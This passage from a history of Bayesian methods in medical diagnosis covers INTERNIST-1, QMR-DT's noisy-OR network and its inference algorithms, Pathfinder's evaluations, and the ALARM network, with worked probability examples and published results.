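Slow computers are the least convincing explanation for the early neglect of probability. Warner's program ran in 1961, and a computer of that period could easily have handled the 40 table entries in the chest clinic's clusters. Faster machines would not have made the full joint table practical either, since doubling a computer's speed allows for only one more yes/no variable.

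The culture of AI was part of the reason. Wright and Good had published their graphs long before MYCIN, and Heckerman also cites a similar representation by Rousseau from 1968, but people trained in logic and programming had little reason to read them. But culture doesn't explain the decisions of MYCIN's builders, who had wanted to use probability and had Suppes to advise them.

Another explanation is that certainty factors worked well enough. Schocken suggested that experienced builders made up for the method's flaws by adding intermediate hypotheses until the remaining evidence was nearly independent. This success helps explain why people kept using certainty factors, but not why they gave up simple Bayes, since de Dombal's program had also performed very well.

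The lack of a usable representation is the explanation that best fits the history. Builders had no practical option between simple Bayes and a table too large to use until the methods of Kim and Pearl in 1983 and Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter in 1988 made networks usable. In 1992, Shortliffe recommended networks in print.

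## INTERNIST-1 and QMR-DT: many diseases in one patient

MYCIN and PROSPECTOR each covered a narrow field. INTERNIST-1, which a group at the University of Pittsburgh began in the early 1970s, covered most of internal medicine, where patients often have several diseases at once. Without using probability theory, its builders devised a way to tell which diseases were competing explanations for the same findings and which might be present together. In the late 1980s, a group based mainly at Stanford turned the same medical knowledge into a Bayesian network called QMR-DT, which let researchers use real patient cases to compare different assumptions about dependency.

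Jack Myers, a former chairman of medicine at Pittsburgh with a photographic memory, was the medical expert behind INTERNIST-1. He worked with the computer scientist Harry Pople, who modelled the program on how Myers reasoned aloud about difficult cases. Myers recalls in *The background of INTERNIST I and QMR* that people jokingly called it "Jack in the box".

Their first attempt used a detailed network of the causes of disease. In *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (2010), Randolph Miller, who joined the project as a medical student, writes that the program's running time grew exponentially with the number of findings. Because the program looked for a single explanation, it also never reached an answer when a patient had two unrelated diseases. The group gave up on this approach after a year.

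### Profiles and points

INTERNIST-1 instead stored a profile of each disease, listing the findings that doctors had reported in patients with it. A contributor usually spent two to four weeks on a profile and read 50 to 250 articles. Myers accepted a finding only if two separate groups had seen it in their own patients. By 1982 the program had more than 500 profiles and about 3,550 findings.

Miller, Pople and Myers (1982), in *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, explain the three numbers that the program used to score a disease:

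| Number | Question it answers | Points, from the lowest value to the highest |
|---|---|---|
| Evoking strength, 0 to 5 | Given this finding, how strongly should one consider this disease? | 1, 4, 10, 20, 40 or 80 if the finding is present |
| Frequency, 1 to 5 | How often do patients with this disease have the finding? | −1, −4, −7, −15 or −30 if the finding is absent |
| Import, 1 to 5 | How important is it to explain this finding in any patient? | −2, −6, −10, −20 or −40 if the disease does not explain it |

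For alcoholic hepatitis, a history of alcoholism has an evoking strength of 2 and jaundice has 1, so the disease scores 14 points in a patient with both. Fever has a frequency of 4, so its absence subtracts 15 points. If the patient also has a finding of import 3 that alcoholic hepatitis does not explain, the total falls by another 10, to −11.

Evoking strength resembles the probability of the disease given the finding, and frequency resembles the probability of the finding given the disease. Bayes' theorem connects these two probabilities, but INTERNIST-1 stored them as separate judgements and added up the points.

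### Sorting rivals from companions

After scoring, the program had a long list of diseases. Some explained the same findings, and others explained different ones. The program took the disease with the highest score and looked for its competitors. Two diseases were competitors if together they explained no more of the findings than one of them did alone.

Suppose a patient has jaundice, dark urine and sharp chest pain. Hepatitis and a blocked bile duct can each explain the jaundice and the dark urine but not the pain, so they are competitors. Pleurisy, an inflammation around the lungs, explains only the pain. Hepatitis and pleurisy together explain more than either does alone, so the program allowed that the patient might have both.

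The program accepted the leading disease once it was at least 90 points ahead of its nearest competitor, whatever its total score. Otherwise it asked more questions. After accepting a diagnosis, it removed the findings that the disease explained and started again with the rest. Diseases with a known link to the accepted one received bonus points, and the program had about 2,600 such links.

This procedure produced a rough form of explaining away, which MYCIN's certainty factors lacked. Once INTERNIST-1 had attributed the jaundice to hepatitis, the jaundice no longer counted in favour of any other disease. But a finding either counted in full or not at all, and the program could not withdraw a diagnosis if later evidence contradicted it.

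### The 1982 evaluation

Miller and colleagues tested the program on difficult cases from Massachusetts General Hospital, which the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published in 1969. They reviewed 42 cases and kept the 19 whose major diagnoses were all in the program's knowledge base. Those patients had 43 major diagnoses between them. For comparison, the researchers used the diagnoses of the hospital's clinicians and of the experts who had discussed the cases in the journal:

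| | INTERNIST-1 | Hospital clinicians | Expert discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and definite | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct but tentative | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Wrong diagnoses made | 11 | 13 | 13 |

INTERNIST-1 found 25 of the 43 diagnoses, compared with 28 for the clinicians and 35 for the experts. This was impressive for a points system covering a broad field, although leaving out cases with diseases missing from its knowledge base helped its score. Miller and colleagues concluded that the program was not reliable enough for use with patients.

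Its most common error, made six times, was to attribute a finding to the wrong cause. In one case it diagnosed hepatic encephalopathy, a disturbance of the brain in liver disease, and treated the diagnosis as explaining the patient's low potassium. But low potassium helps bring on that condition and does not result from it. The program should have looked for another cause of the low potassium, but the disease's profile listed causes and effects without distinguishing them.

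The points system also counted overlapping findings twice. People with high blood levels of conjugated bilirubin, a bile pigment, usually also have bilirubin in their urine. Each finding added 10 points to the score for alcoholic hepatitis, though the second added little information. Miller and colleagues proposed an intermediate variable for abnormal bilirubin metabolism, which would explain both findings and receive a single weight. A Bayesian network handles several news reports based on one interview in the same way.

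Pople began work on a successor, CADUCEUS, with intermediate states of this kind. Myers grew frustrated with the effort it required. Miller reports that Myers had already spent a person-decade on the profiles and said he did not have another "person-century" left.

Miller and Myers instead kept the profiles and built Quick Medical Reference (QMR), a program for personal computers. A consultation with INTERNIST-1 took 60 to 90 minutes, while QMR took seconds or minutes to answer specific questions, such as which diseases could explain a few puzzling findings. QMR went on sale in the 1990s. Hudson, Jackson and colleagues tested it and three rival programs on 105 cases in *Performance of Four Computer-Based Diagnostic Systems* (1994). On average, the programs suggested fewer than half of the diagnoses that experts considered reasonable, but each suggested about two relevant diagnoses per case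 that the experts had not thought of.

### Turning the profiles into a network

The QMR-DT project included Heckerman, Henrion, Horvitz and Cooper, who had all argued for probability in the disputes of the 1980s. They chose QMR partly because it was so large. If a network could handle it, critics could no longer say that probability was practical only for small problems. The group could not use simple Bayes because so many patients had more than one disease.

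*Probabilistic Diagnosis Using a Reformulation of the INTERNIST-1/QMR Knowledge Base* (Shwe, Middleton and colleagues, 1991) describes a two-layer network in which 40,740 arrows run from 534 diseases in the upper layer to 4,040 findings in the lower layer. A patient may have any number of these diseases.

Some findings had 150 possible causes, far too many for an ordinary probability table, so the group used Kim and Pearl's noisy-OR. Each disease that is present has its own chance of producing the finding, called its causal strength, *q*. The finding is absent only if every disease that is present fails to produce it:

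P(finding absent | diseases present) = (1 − leak) × (1 − q₁) × (1 − q₂) × …

The formula has one factor for each disease that is present and can cause the finding. The leak is the probability that the finding appears when none of its listed causes is present. It covers false positives and diseases missing from the network, as Middleton, Shwe and colleagues (1991) explain in the second part of the same paper. The formula needs 151 numbers for a finding with 150 possible causes.

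The group took most of the numbers from the old profiles. Miller judged that the five frequency values meant probabilities of 2.5%, 20%, 50%, 80% and 98.5%. The group derived the leaks from the import values, since a finding that doctors can easily ignore often appears without a serious cause. INTERNIST-1 had no priors, so the group calculated them from the records of about 192,000 patients discharged from American hospitals in 1984. The network did not need evoking strengths, because it could calculate the probability of a disease given a finding.

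The new model still left out many dependencies. Shwe and colleagues gave examples of their own assumptions failing, and planned to correct the ones that did the most damage:

| Assumption | Where it fails |
|---|---|
| Diseases occur independently of one another | Aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, greatly increases the chance of heart failure |
| Findings are independent once the diseases are known | An overactive parathyroid gland causes both constipation and muscle weakness by raising calcium in the blood, so one makes the other more likely |
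| A disease is either present or absent | Signs of severe cirrhosis tend to occur together, because they all depend on how advanced it is |

QMR-DT was in one respect a step backwards, because it lacked INTERNIST-1's links between diseases. In *An Empirical Analysis of Likelihood-Weighting Simulation on a Large, Multiply-Connected Belief Network*, Shwe and Cooper (1990) found a case where this probably mattered. The patient had mitral stenosis, another narrowed heart valve and, as a result, high pressure in the arteries of the lungs. The network gave mitral stenosis a probability of 80%, but it gave only 0.07% to "secondary" pulmonary hypertension, the correct diagnosis, and 99% to the "primary" form, which has no such cause. Shwe and Cooper attributed the error to the missing arrow from mitral stenosis to secondary pulmonary hypertension, a link that QMR did contain.

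### Two diseases and two findings

A small example shows what the noisy-OR adds. Disease A has a prior of 0.01 and a causal strength of 0.8, while disease B has a prior of 0.05 and a causal strength of 0.6. Either can cause each of two findings, both findings have a leak of 0.02, and the patient has both of them. If only A is present, for example, the probability of each finding is 1 − 0.98 × 0.2 = 0.804. There are four possibilities:

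| Diseases present | Prior | Probability of each finding | Prior × probability of both findings | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.9405 | 0.020 | 0.0004 | 1.5% |
| A only | 0.0095 | 0.804 | 0.0061 | 24.3% |
| B only | 0.0495 | 0.608 | 0.0183 | 72.5% |
| Both | 0.0005 | 0.922 | 0.0004 | 1.7% |

Adding the rows that contain each disease gives a probability of 26% for A and 74% for B.

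The alternative is to update the probability of each disease separately, ignoring the others. Moshe Ben-Bassat described this method in 1980 and called it "multimembership Bayes". It allows a patient to have several diseases at once, but it is mathematically equivalent to MYCIN's parallel formula under Heckerman's interpretation and makes the same independence assumptions.

Averaged over whether the patient has B, each finding has a probability of 0.810 with A and 0.049 without it, a likelihood ratio of 16.4. Separate updating multiplies the prior odds of A by this ratio twice, a factor of 269, which gives A a probability of 73%. The same method gives 96% for B. If both figures were right, the probability that the patient has both diseases would be at least 69%, but the correct probability is 1.7%.

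The mistake comes from the second finding. In a patient without A, the first finding raises the probability of B from 5% to 62%, and B would make the second finding likely too. The second finding is therefore much weaker evidence for A than the first, with a ratio of about 2.1 instead of 16.4. The correct ratio for both findings together is 35.

Simple Bayes happens to do well on this patient, who almost certainly has exactly one of the diseases. It does badly on a patient with two findings that only A can cause and two more that only B can cause, with the same strengths and leaks:

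| Method | Two shared findings: A | Two shared findings: B | Two findings for each disease: A | Two findings for each disease: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy-OR network | 26% | 74% | 94% | 98% |
| Separate updating | 73% | 96% | 94% | 98% |
| Simple Bayes | 26% | 74% | 26% | 74% |

Separate updating is exact for the patient with four findings, because the diseases share no findings. Simple Bayes gives the same answer for both patients, because the probabilities it assigns to the diseases must add up to 100%, however strong the evidence for each one.

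### Twenty difficult patients

Heckerman and Shwe (1993), in *Diagnosis of Multiple Faults*, compared the three methods on 20 published cases from the *American Journal of Medicine*. Each patient had 18 to 51 positive findings, and 11 had more than one disease. Pathologists had established the diagnoses at autopsy. All three methods used probabilities from QMR-DT, so any differences in their answers came from their assumptions about dependency.

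The errors followed the same pattern as in the small example. In case 1, where the patient had four diseases, the noisy-OR network gave five diseases a probability above 0.5. Separate updating gave 43 of the top 50 diseases a probability above 0.5, and simple Bayes gave none. Heckerman and Shwe had expected errors in these directions but were surprised by their size.

A doctor could do little with a list of 43 probable diseases. Similar arithmetic had been tolerable in MYCIN because one prescription could cover several organisms, but no treatment covers 43 diseases of different organs.

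Overall, the noisy-OR network's probabilities agreed best with the autopsies, but it failed badly in some cases, ranking the true disease 116th in case 2, 212th in case 6 and 74th in case 18. Simple Bayes came closer than the network in cases 8 and 17. All five of these patients had a single disease, which is what simple Bayes assumes. Heckerman and Shwe pointed out that an autopsy shows what the patient had, which is not always the most probable diagnosis given the evidence at the time.

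Shwe and Cooper had already noticed that the network tended to diagnose too many diseases. In two difficult cases, the combinations it found most probable contained about ten diseases, although pathologists had found five in one patient and three in the other. They suspected that the noisy-OR was the cause, but overlapping findings may also have contributed. Suppose a rare disease has a prior of 1 in 1,000 and would explain two findings, each with a leak of 1% and a causal strength of 0.8. Adding the disease makes the pair of findings more than 6,000 times as probable, which outweighs the low prior. If the two findings are one fact recorded twice, the correct factor is only about 80, which doesn't outweigh the prior, and the diagnosis should leave the disease out.

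The comparison is good evidence that separate updating exaggerates when diseases share many findings. It is weaker evidence about how accurate noisy-OR diagnosis is, because it used only 20 cases, Heckerman and Shwe did not calculate an overall score, and the network's probabilities were estimates.

### The cost of an exact answer

The group had to use estimates because exact answers would have taken too long. With 534 diseases, there are 2⁵³⁴ possible combinations. Shwe and Cooper calculated that a machine doing 100 billion multiplications a second would need more than 10¹⁴⁴ years to go through them all. Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter's clustering method did not help because the clusters would be far too large.

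Heckerman found a much faster method for this type of network, called Quickscore, and described it in *A Tractable Inference Algorithm for Diagnosing Multiple Diseases* (1989). It exploits the fact that absent findings are easy to deal with. A finding is absent only if the leak and every disease fail to produce it, and these failures are independent, so the program can calculate one factor for each disease and multiply them. For a finding in the example, that gives:

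0.98 × (0.01 × 0.2 + 0.99) × (0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95) = 0.943

A similar product gives 0.911 for the probability that both findings are absent. The probability that both are present then follows by subtraction:

1 − 0.943 − 0.943 + 0.911 = 0.025

This matches the total of the fourth column in the table of four possibilities. The program does not have to list the combinations of diseases, so adding a disease adds only one factor to each product. But each positive finding doubles the number of products. Two findings require four products, nine require 512, and 36 require about 69 billion.

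On a Macintosh II, Quickscore could usually process nine positive findings in less than a minute. *Search-based Methods to Bound Diagnostic Probabilities in Very Large Belief Nets* (Henrion, 1991) reports a time of about ten minutes for 12. *Variational Probabilistic Inference and the QMR-DT Network* (Jaakkola and Jordan, 1999) studied 48 of the difficult published cases, which had a median of 36 positive findings, and estimated that Quickscore would need an average of 50 years per case.

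### Sampling, searching and bounding

For the 20-case comparison, Heckerman and Shwe used random sampling, which took up to three hours a case, while the other two methods took less than a second. The sampling program repeatedly picked a set of diseases at random and weighted the set by how well it accounted for the findings. As the program ran, it began to favor diseases that had appeared in highly weighted sets. Shwe and Cooper found that without this last step, even 16 hours of sampling gave poor results.

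Jaakkola and Jordan later raised doubts about this kind of sampling. They ran their own version of the program twice on each of their 48 cases, with 400,000 samples per run, and the two runs often disagreed. Heckerman and Shwe's runs, which used 70,000 to 100,000 samples per case, passed a convergence test, but some of the figures for the noisy-OR network, possibly including the three very low rankings, may still reflect sampling error.

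Henrion tried searching for the most probable combinations of diseases instead. His program started with no diseases and added whichever one most improved the explanation. In a noisy-OR network, a disease never becomes more useful as others are added, so the program could safely skip many combinations. Henrion expected combinations of more than five or six diseases to have negligible probability. That may hold for simpler cases, but Shwe and Cooper found combinations of about ten diseases in difficult ones.

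Jaakkola and Jordan's own solution was a variational method, which replaces a difficult calculation with an easier one adjusted to fit as closely as possible. Positive findings are difficult because their probability does not split into a separate factor for each disease. Jaakkola and Jordan replaced this probability with an upper bound that does split. The bound has an adjustable setting for each finding, and the program chooses the settings that make the bound on the probability of all the findings together as low as possible. It then uses Quickscore for the 8 to 16 findings that the approximation fits worst.

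Each approximated finding therefore supports every disease separately, as in MYCIN, but the strength of that support depends on what else the patient has. This preserves some of the competition between diseases with a fraction of the computation.

Four of the 48 cases had few enough positive findings for an exact answer, which took an average of 27 seconds on a 1990s workstation. The variational method took 0.11 seconds with eight findings treated exactly. A doctor would have had to read only the top 23 diseases on its list to be sure of including the 20 most probable.

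The harder cases had no exact answers to compare with, so Jaakkola and Jordan used the 24 cases in which both long sampling runs were consistent with their method's upper and lower limits. In these cases, the variational method took 0.29 seconds per case and ranked all of the 20 most probable diseases in its top 30. Sampling for about nine seconds ranked them all in its top 70. The test left out the half of the cases where sampling was least reliable, which may also have been the hardest for the variational method.

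The method could also calculate guaranteed upper and lower limits for the probability of each disease. Across all 48 cases, the limits were close together for about a third of the diseases, but for nearly half they were too far apart to be informative. Quickscore caused part of the problem because it finds a very small number by adding and subtracting much larger ones. With 16 or more positive findings, rounding errors began to make the answer unreliable.

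## Pathfinder: what modelling dependencies gained in practice

Unlike QMR-DT, Pathfinder allowed only one disease at a time, but its builders eventually added arrows between the findings, which QMR-DT lacked. They tested the program before and after adding the arrows, so the project offers some direct evidence of how much it helps to model dependencies.

Pathfinder helps surgical pathologists, doctors who examine tissue under a microscope, diagnose diseases of the lymph nodes, small organs of the immune system. Heckerman, Horvitz and Larry Fagan at Stanford began the project in 1983 with Bharat Nathwani, a pathologist at the University of Southern California, who supplied the medical knowledge. Heckerman (1991) explains in *Probabilistic Similarity Networks* that non-specialists disagree with experts about lymph-node diagnoses as much as half the time, and that mistakes can be lethal. Immediate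 treatment cures about 90% of patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, but fewer than 20% are cured if a pathologist mistakes it for a harmless infection and treatment begins only when major symptoms appear.

### One disease in one piece of tissue

The program covered more than 60 diseases, including 25 benign ones, 9 types of Hodgkin's disease and 18 other lymphomas. It used more than 100 features that a pathologist could recognise under the microscope. Each feature, such as the percentage of the tissue taken up by follicles (rounded clusters of immune cells), had several possible values.

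In one session, the user reported that follicles filled more than 90% of the tissue, lay back to back and had marked polarity. Pathfinder suggested looking next for monocytoid cells, a kind of immune cell. Their presence would raise the probability of early AIDS relative to that of a benign overgrowth of follicles more than a hundredfold, and their absence would lower it almost tenfold. The user reported that the cells were prominent, which left early AIDS as the only possibility.

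A patient can have two lymph-node diseases at once, but they almost always occupy different nodes or different parts of the same node, so a pathologist can diagnose each area separately. Simple Bayes' assumption that only one disease is present was therefore nearly correct here.

The assumption that features are independent given the disease was inaccurate. In certain diseases, for example, abundant follicles make it much more likely that the sinuses, the channels between them, are partly or completely destroyed.

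The builders handled the obvious dependencies by merging features. For example, necrosis (dead tissue) can be extensive or not, and can occur in one place or several. Because its size and distribution are strongly related, they merged the two into one feature with four values, such as "extensive and focal". Simple Bayes then used one probability for the combination instead of multiplying two.

Merging is practical only for small groups of features, because the numbers of values multiply. Three features with three values each can have 27 combinations, though sometimes most of these are impossible or irrelevant. A later version of Pathfinder merged the number, size and location of nucleoli (small bodies inside the cell nucleus) into one feature with only five values, partly because size and location don't apply when there are no nucleoli.

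### Three methods, one set of probabilities

Pathfinder first combined evidence by a method inspired by Dempster-Shafer theory. The group later switched to simple Bayes without telling Nathwani, who ran several cases and asked, "What did you do to the program? This is fantastic!" *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods* (Heckerman, 1988) recounts this and reports a formal test of the two methods and odds-likelihood updating.

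Odds-likelihood updating multiplies each disease's odds separately by likelihood ratios, as PROSPECTOR did and MYCIN did in effect. All three methods used Nathwani's priors and his probabilities for each feature given each disease.

The Dempster-Shafer method started from the probability of a disease given each observation alone, and combined these probabilities with the formula that MYCIN used for supporting rules. Heckerman called it "naive", and admitted that he and its other inventors had known little about uncertain reasoning. The method counted a disease's prior again with every observation. If a disease has a prior of 10% and ten observations are irrelevant to it, each still contributes 10%, and the combined result reaches 65%. The method could only add support, so evidence against a disease had no effect.

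Odds-likelihood updating had a different problem. It assumes that observations are independent given that a disease is absent, which Johnson's theorem all but rules out for a list of mutually exclusive diseases. Its probabilities therefore do not add up to 1, and Heckerman had to rescale them. His paper shows the effect with three equally likely diseases and a series of observations that are each most probable under disease A. After ten observations, the probabilities are:

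| | Probability of each observation | Likelihood ratio | Odds-likelihood, before rescaling | Odds-likelihood, after rescaling | Simple Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease A | 0.8 | 2.0 | 99.8% | 57% | 95% |
| Disease B | 0.6 | 1.2 | 75.6% | 43% | 5% |
| Disease C | 0.2 | 0.29 | 0.0% | 0% | 0% |

The unscaled probabilities add up to 175%. Rescaling them to total 100% leaves A only slightly ahead of B. Each observation counts in favour of B because it is more probable under B than under the average of A and C, even though it is most probable under A. With more observations, the rescaled probabilities of A and B both approach 50%, while the correct probability of A approaches 100%.

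### The 1988 results

Heckerman randomly selected 26 cases, each with a different diagnosis, from those that other pathologists had referred to Nathwani. A trainee pathologist entered the observations. Heckerman then dropped two cases in which Nathwani found the observations confusing and both simple Bayes and odds-likelihood updating gave every disease a probability of zero. Dropping these cases made both methods appear to perform better.

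The evaluation compared the three methods' answers with Nathwani's judgement rather than with the patient's actual disease, because the actual disease need not be the most probable one given the evidence. Nathwani saw the same observations as the program and gave a probability for each disease, once unaided and once after seeing the methods' answers. Seeing them made no significant difference. He also rated each method's answer from 0 to 10, viewing them in random order.

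To measure how much the errors mattered, Nathwani judged how bad it would be to have each disease and receive each possible diagnosis. He expressed this as the risk of immediate, painless death that he would accept to avoid the situation and be healthy. The unit is the micromort, a one-in-a-million chance of death. A method's loss is the expected harm from following its diagnosis instead of the best one according to Nathwani's second set of probabilities. Heckerman weighted the averages by how common each patient's disease was:

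| | Average rating | Average loss, in micromorts | Diagnoses that matched the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Bayes | 8.52 | 831 | 17 of 24 |
| Odds-likelihood updating | 7.33 | 831 | 17 of 24 |
| Dempster-Shafer method | 0.03 | 10,587 | 12 of 24 |

The Dempster-Shafer method's extra loss was equivalent to about a 1 in 100 chance of death, and was statistically significant (p = 0.004). This shows that the choice of method can matter a great deal in a large system, which some researchers had denied. The result is weak evidence about Dempster-Shafer theory itself, because the group had applied it crudely.

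The comparison between simple Bayes and odds-likelihood updating is closer. Nathwani rated simple Bayes clearly higher on average, although the significance level was 0.07, weaker than the usual 0.05. The two methods had the same loss, because in 20 of the 24 cases 95% of the probability fell on diseases with the same treatment and outlook, so flatter probabilities rarely changed the decision. A teaching slide, *Studies of Pathfinder Diagnostic Performance*, later said that simple Bayes did "considerably better" than certainty factors, which is true of the ratings at most.

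In five cases, Nathwani preferred the odds-likelihood answer. Heckerman suspected that some features were still dependent after the merging, so both methods counted the same evidence more than once. This made simple Bayes overconfident, but the flattening effect of odds-likelihood updating partly cancelled the error.

The tests also exposed mistakes in the probabilities. Nathwani had been too quick to say that a disease never produced a certain feature, which meant giving that feature a probability of zero. Simple Bayes multiplies probabilities, so a single zero rules out a disease whatever the other evidence. In preliminary evaluations, Heckerman found that such zeros had eliminated the correct disease in more than 10% of cases.

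Nathwani had also worked through all the features of one disease before going on to the next, and realised that he much preferred to compare one feature across diseases. He re-estimated the whole table this way, taking more care over unlikely events. This version, later called Pathfinder 1, still used simple Bayes.

### Asking about two diseases at a time

In 1986, Heckerman and Nathwani tried and failed to draw a Bayesian network with arrows between dependent features. Heckerman asked whether, given any disease, seeing one feature changed the probability of another. Nathwani sometimes replied, "I've never thought about these two features at the same time before." Each feature helped him distinguish a different group of diseases, and he never confused the two groups.

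Heckerman solved this with what he called a similarity network. The expert first links diseases that a pathologist might confuse, until a path connects every pair of diseases. For each link, the expert then draws a small Bayesian network, assuming that the patient has one of the two linked diseases. The network contains only the features that help to tell those diseases apart, with arrows between any that are dependent. A program combines the small networks by keeping every feature and arrow that appears in any of them.

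Heckerman's introductory example has five causes of a sore throat and needs four small networks. In the network for strep throat and viral infection, pus on the tonsils depends on whether neither, one or both tonsils are involved. A patient who has a high fever or abdominal pain is also more likely to look very ill. The network for two other causes, an abscess beside the tonsil and an infection of the tonsil tissue, has no arrows between findings.

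Combining the networks is valid because leaving two features out of a small network implies that they behave the same way in both diseases. If they are dependent in one disease, they must be dependent in the other. The same argument applies along the chain of links until it reaches two diseases that the features help to distinguish, and the expert will have drawn the arrow in the network for those two. If two features never appear in the same small network, they must be independent given the disease. The method therefore provided the answers that Nathwani could not give.

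Heckerman's proof assumes that no probability is zero, but Pathfinder still contained many legitimate zeros. Nathwani therefore spent more than eight hours checking the combined network directly, which he described as "quite painful".

The arrows also increased the number of probabilities the program needed. To reduce the work, Heckerman had Nathwani sort the diseases into groups for each feature and give one set of probabilities per group. The amount of necrosis, for instance, depends mainly on how aggressive a disease is, so Nathwani grouped the diseases by aggressiveness. He ended up supplying fewer numbers for the new network, Pathfinder 2, than he had for Pathfinder 1:

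| | Pathfinder 1 | Pathfinder 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to list diseases and features | 8 | 8 |
| Hours to build the similarity network | None | 35 |
| Hours to estimate probabilities | 35–40 | 39 |
| Probabilities the program needed | 16,620 | 74,854 |
| Probabilities Nathwani supplied | 16,620 | 13,736 |

Some dependencies were still too complicated to include in full. The percentages of six types of cell cannot add up to more than 100, so each depends on all the others. The builders gave the six a common child, "total 100%", and set it to true. As with the burglar alarm, this made the causes dependent, which ruled out impossible combinations without arrows between the cell types.

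The new network could also be slow. Pathfinder 2 usually updated its probabilities in less than a second, but updating took almost 20 minutes for a few features in its largest group of dependent features. The program summed over every combination of values within a group, and did not yet use a faster method such as Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter's.

### Pathfinder 1 against Pathfinder 2

Heckerman and Nathwani (1992), in *An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder*, compared the two versions on 53 referred cases. A community pathologist entered what she saw under the microscope, and Nathwani rated the answers without knowing which version had produced them. His own probabilities, based on her observations, again served as the standard:

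| | Pathfinder 1 | Pathfinder 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 7.99 | 8.94 |
| Diagnoses that matched the standard | 47 of 53 | 50 of 53 |
| Average loss, in micromorts | 340 | 16 |

The difference in ratings was highly significant (p = 0.007), but the difference in loss was less certain (p = 0.08). Nathwani said he would pay about $20 to avoid one micromort, which makes Pathfinder 2 worth roughly $6,000 more per patient. At a combined rate of $400 an hour for the two builders, the roughly 40 extra hours of work would pay for themselves after three patients.

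That estimate depends almost entirely on three patients. In the case-by-case results in Heckerman's book, their losses of 3,269, 3,269 and 11,358 micromorts make up 99% of Pathfinder 1's total. Pathfinder 2 had no loss on any of them. On the other 50 patients, Pathfinder 1 lost about 2 micromorts on average and Pathfinder 2 about 17. Avoiding a few disastrous errors may well be the main benefit of a better model, but three patients are too few to estimate the size of that benefit.

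Heckerman and Nathwani also looked for the causes of the improvement in the 12 cases where the rating rose by more than 1.5 points. Some cases had more than one cause:

| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| Arrows led to better estimates of probabilities | 5 |
| Grouping diseases led to better estimates | 4 |
| The pathologist had observed features that were dependent | 3 |
| Nathwani had learned more since Pathfinder 1 | 2 |
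| Pathfinder 2 split a disease into subtypes | 1 |
| Better estimates for unknown reasons | 2 |

The arrows helped directly in only three cases. More often they made the questions easier for Nathwani to answer. For Pathfinder 1, he had to estimate the colour of the material inside large cells for each disease, which meant averaging over several kinds of large cell in his head. For Pathfinder 2, he first estimated how often each kind occurs in the disease, then the colour for each kind.

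Some of the improvement also came from correcting probabilities that had been set to zero. Nathwani had said that clusters of a certain immune cell never occur in most lymph-node diseases. During the 1988 test he saw a few where he had not expected them, and he looked out for them in his daily work before estimating the probabilities again.

The case involving subtypes resembles Pratt's objection to treating all smokers alike in the chest clinic. One form of necrotizing lymphadenitis always causes necrosis and sometimes produces many plasma cells, another kind of immune cell. The other form never produces many plasma cells and does not always cause necrosis. A patient with many plasma cells and no necrosis therefore has neither form. A program that combines the two forms and treats the features as independent would wrongly keep the disease on its list of possible diagnoses.

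Pathfinder 2 did worse by the same margin in three cases. In one of them, the builders had failed to keep the probabilities consistent. If a disease always causes necrosis, nobody needs to estimate what its tissue looks like without necrosis. But if the expert later decides that necrosis can be absent, the builders have to add those estimates, which is easy to forget. The comparison was also slightly unfair to Pathfinder 2, because the builders had refined Pathfinder 1 on more than 300 imagined cases and Pathfinder 2 on only about 70.

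The test measured how closely Pathfinder 2 agreed with Nathwani, not how often either was right, so it does not support Heckerman and Nathwani's conclusion that the program was at least as accurate as he was. They also report that when they used the patients' true diseases as the standard, a non-specialist's mistakes in recognising features completely hid the difference between the two versions. For many users, help with recognising features might have been more useful than modelling the dependencies.

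### Which change gained more

Replacing odds-likelihood updating with simple Bayes raised the average rating by 1.2 points, and moving from Pathfinder 1 to Pathfinder 2 raised it by 0.95. These gains were measured on different cases and versions of the program, so the difference between them means little. The losses suggest that modelling dependencies mattered more than replacing odds-likelihood updating. That replacement did not reduce the loss, while moving to Pathfinder 2 reduced it by 324 micromorts per patient, although almost all of the reduction came from three patients and some of it may have come from better estimates.

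Correcting the zeros may have helped more than either change. The zeros had caused wrong diagnoses in more than 10% of the early cases, while Pathfinder 2 matched the standard in only three more of the 53 cases than Pathfinder 1 did. Heckerman considered the zeros, and Nathwani's discomfort with his own early estimates, more serious than the missing dependencies.

Simple Bayes had already done well despite its false assumption. Heckerman (2023) recalls in *Heckerthoughts* that the early version worked so well that he, Horvitz and Nathwani founded a company, Intellipath, to build similar programs for other tissues. Merging the most dependent features must have helped, and without it, a program could do much worse. Heckerman's book cites a 1978 study by Fryback in which dependencies among features made simple Bayes significantly less accurate as the number of features grew.

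Pathfinder's results also rest on one expert, whom Heckerman had trained in estimating probabilities. This expert supplied the probabilities, the standard of comparison and the values for each outcome. By July 1991, other builders had used similarity networks and disease groups in programs for sleep disorders, jet-engine failures and gas turbines. This shows that the techniques were practical elsewhere, but not that modelling dependencies made those programs more accurate.

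The finding that odds-likelihood updating did no harm to patients is even harder to generalise. Heckerman could rescale the resulting probabilities only because each patient had exactly one disease. He could not do this in his later study with Shwe, where patients could have several diseases and updating each disease separately gave badly wrong results.

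## The ALARM patient-monitoring network: learning dependencies from data

Pathfinder 2 took more than 80 hours to build, and all its arrows and probabilities came from one expert. Many fields have no such expert available but do have records of past cases. Around 1990, researchers began writing programs to learn both the arrows and probabilities of a Bayesian network from such records. They tested many of these programs on ALARM, a network for monitoring patients under anaesthesia.

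ALARM stands for "A Logical Alarm Reduction Mechanism". Ingo Beinlich built the network from the medical literature and his own experience as an anaesthesiologist, and published it in 1989 with Greg Cooper and two other colleagues. He spent about 10 hours on the graph and about 20 on the probability tables. The network has 37 variables and 46 arrows. Eight variables are diagnoses, 16 are findings, and 13 link the diagnoses to the findings. For example, too little anaesthetic makes the patient release adrenaline, which raises the heart rate and therefore the reading on the heart monitor.

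ALARM became a test bed because its true graph is known. Researchers can simulate as many patients as they like, give a program the data without the graph, and count the mistakes in the graph it learns. With real hospital records, they can't check a program's answer this way because nobody knows the true graph. ALARM is also large enough to be a challenge. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) still lists it, along with the chest clinic, among the standard test networks.

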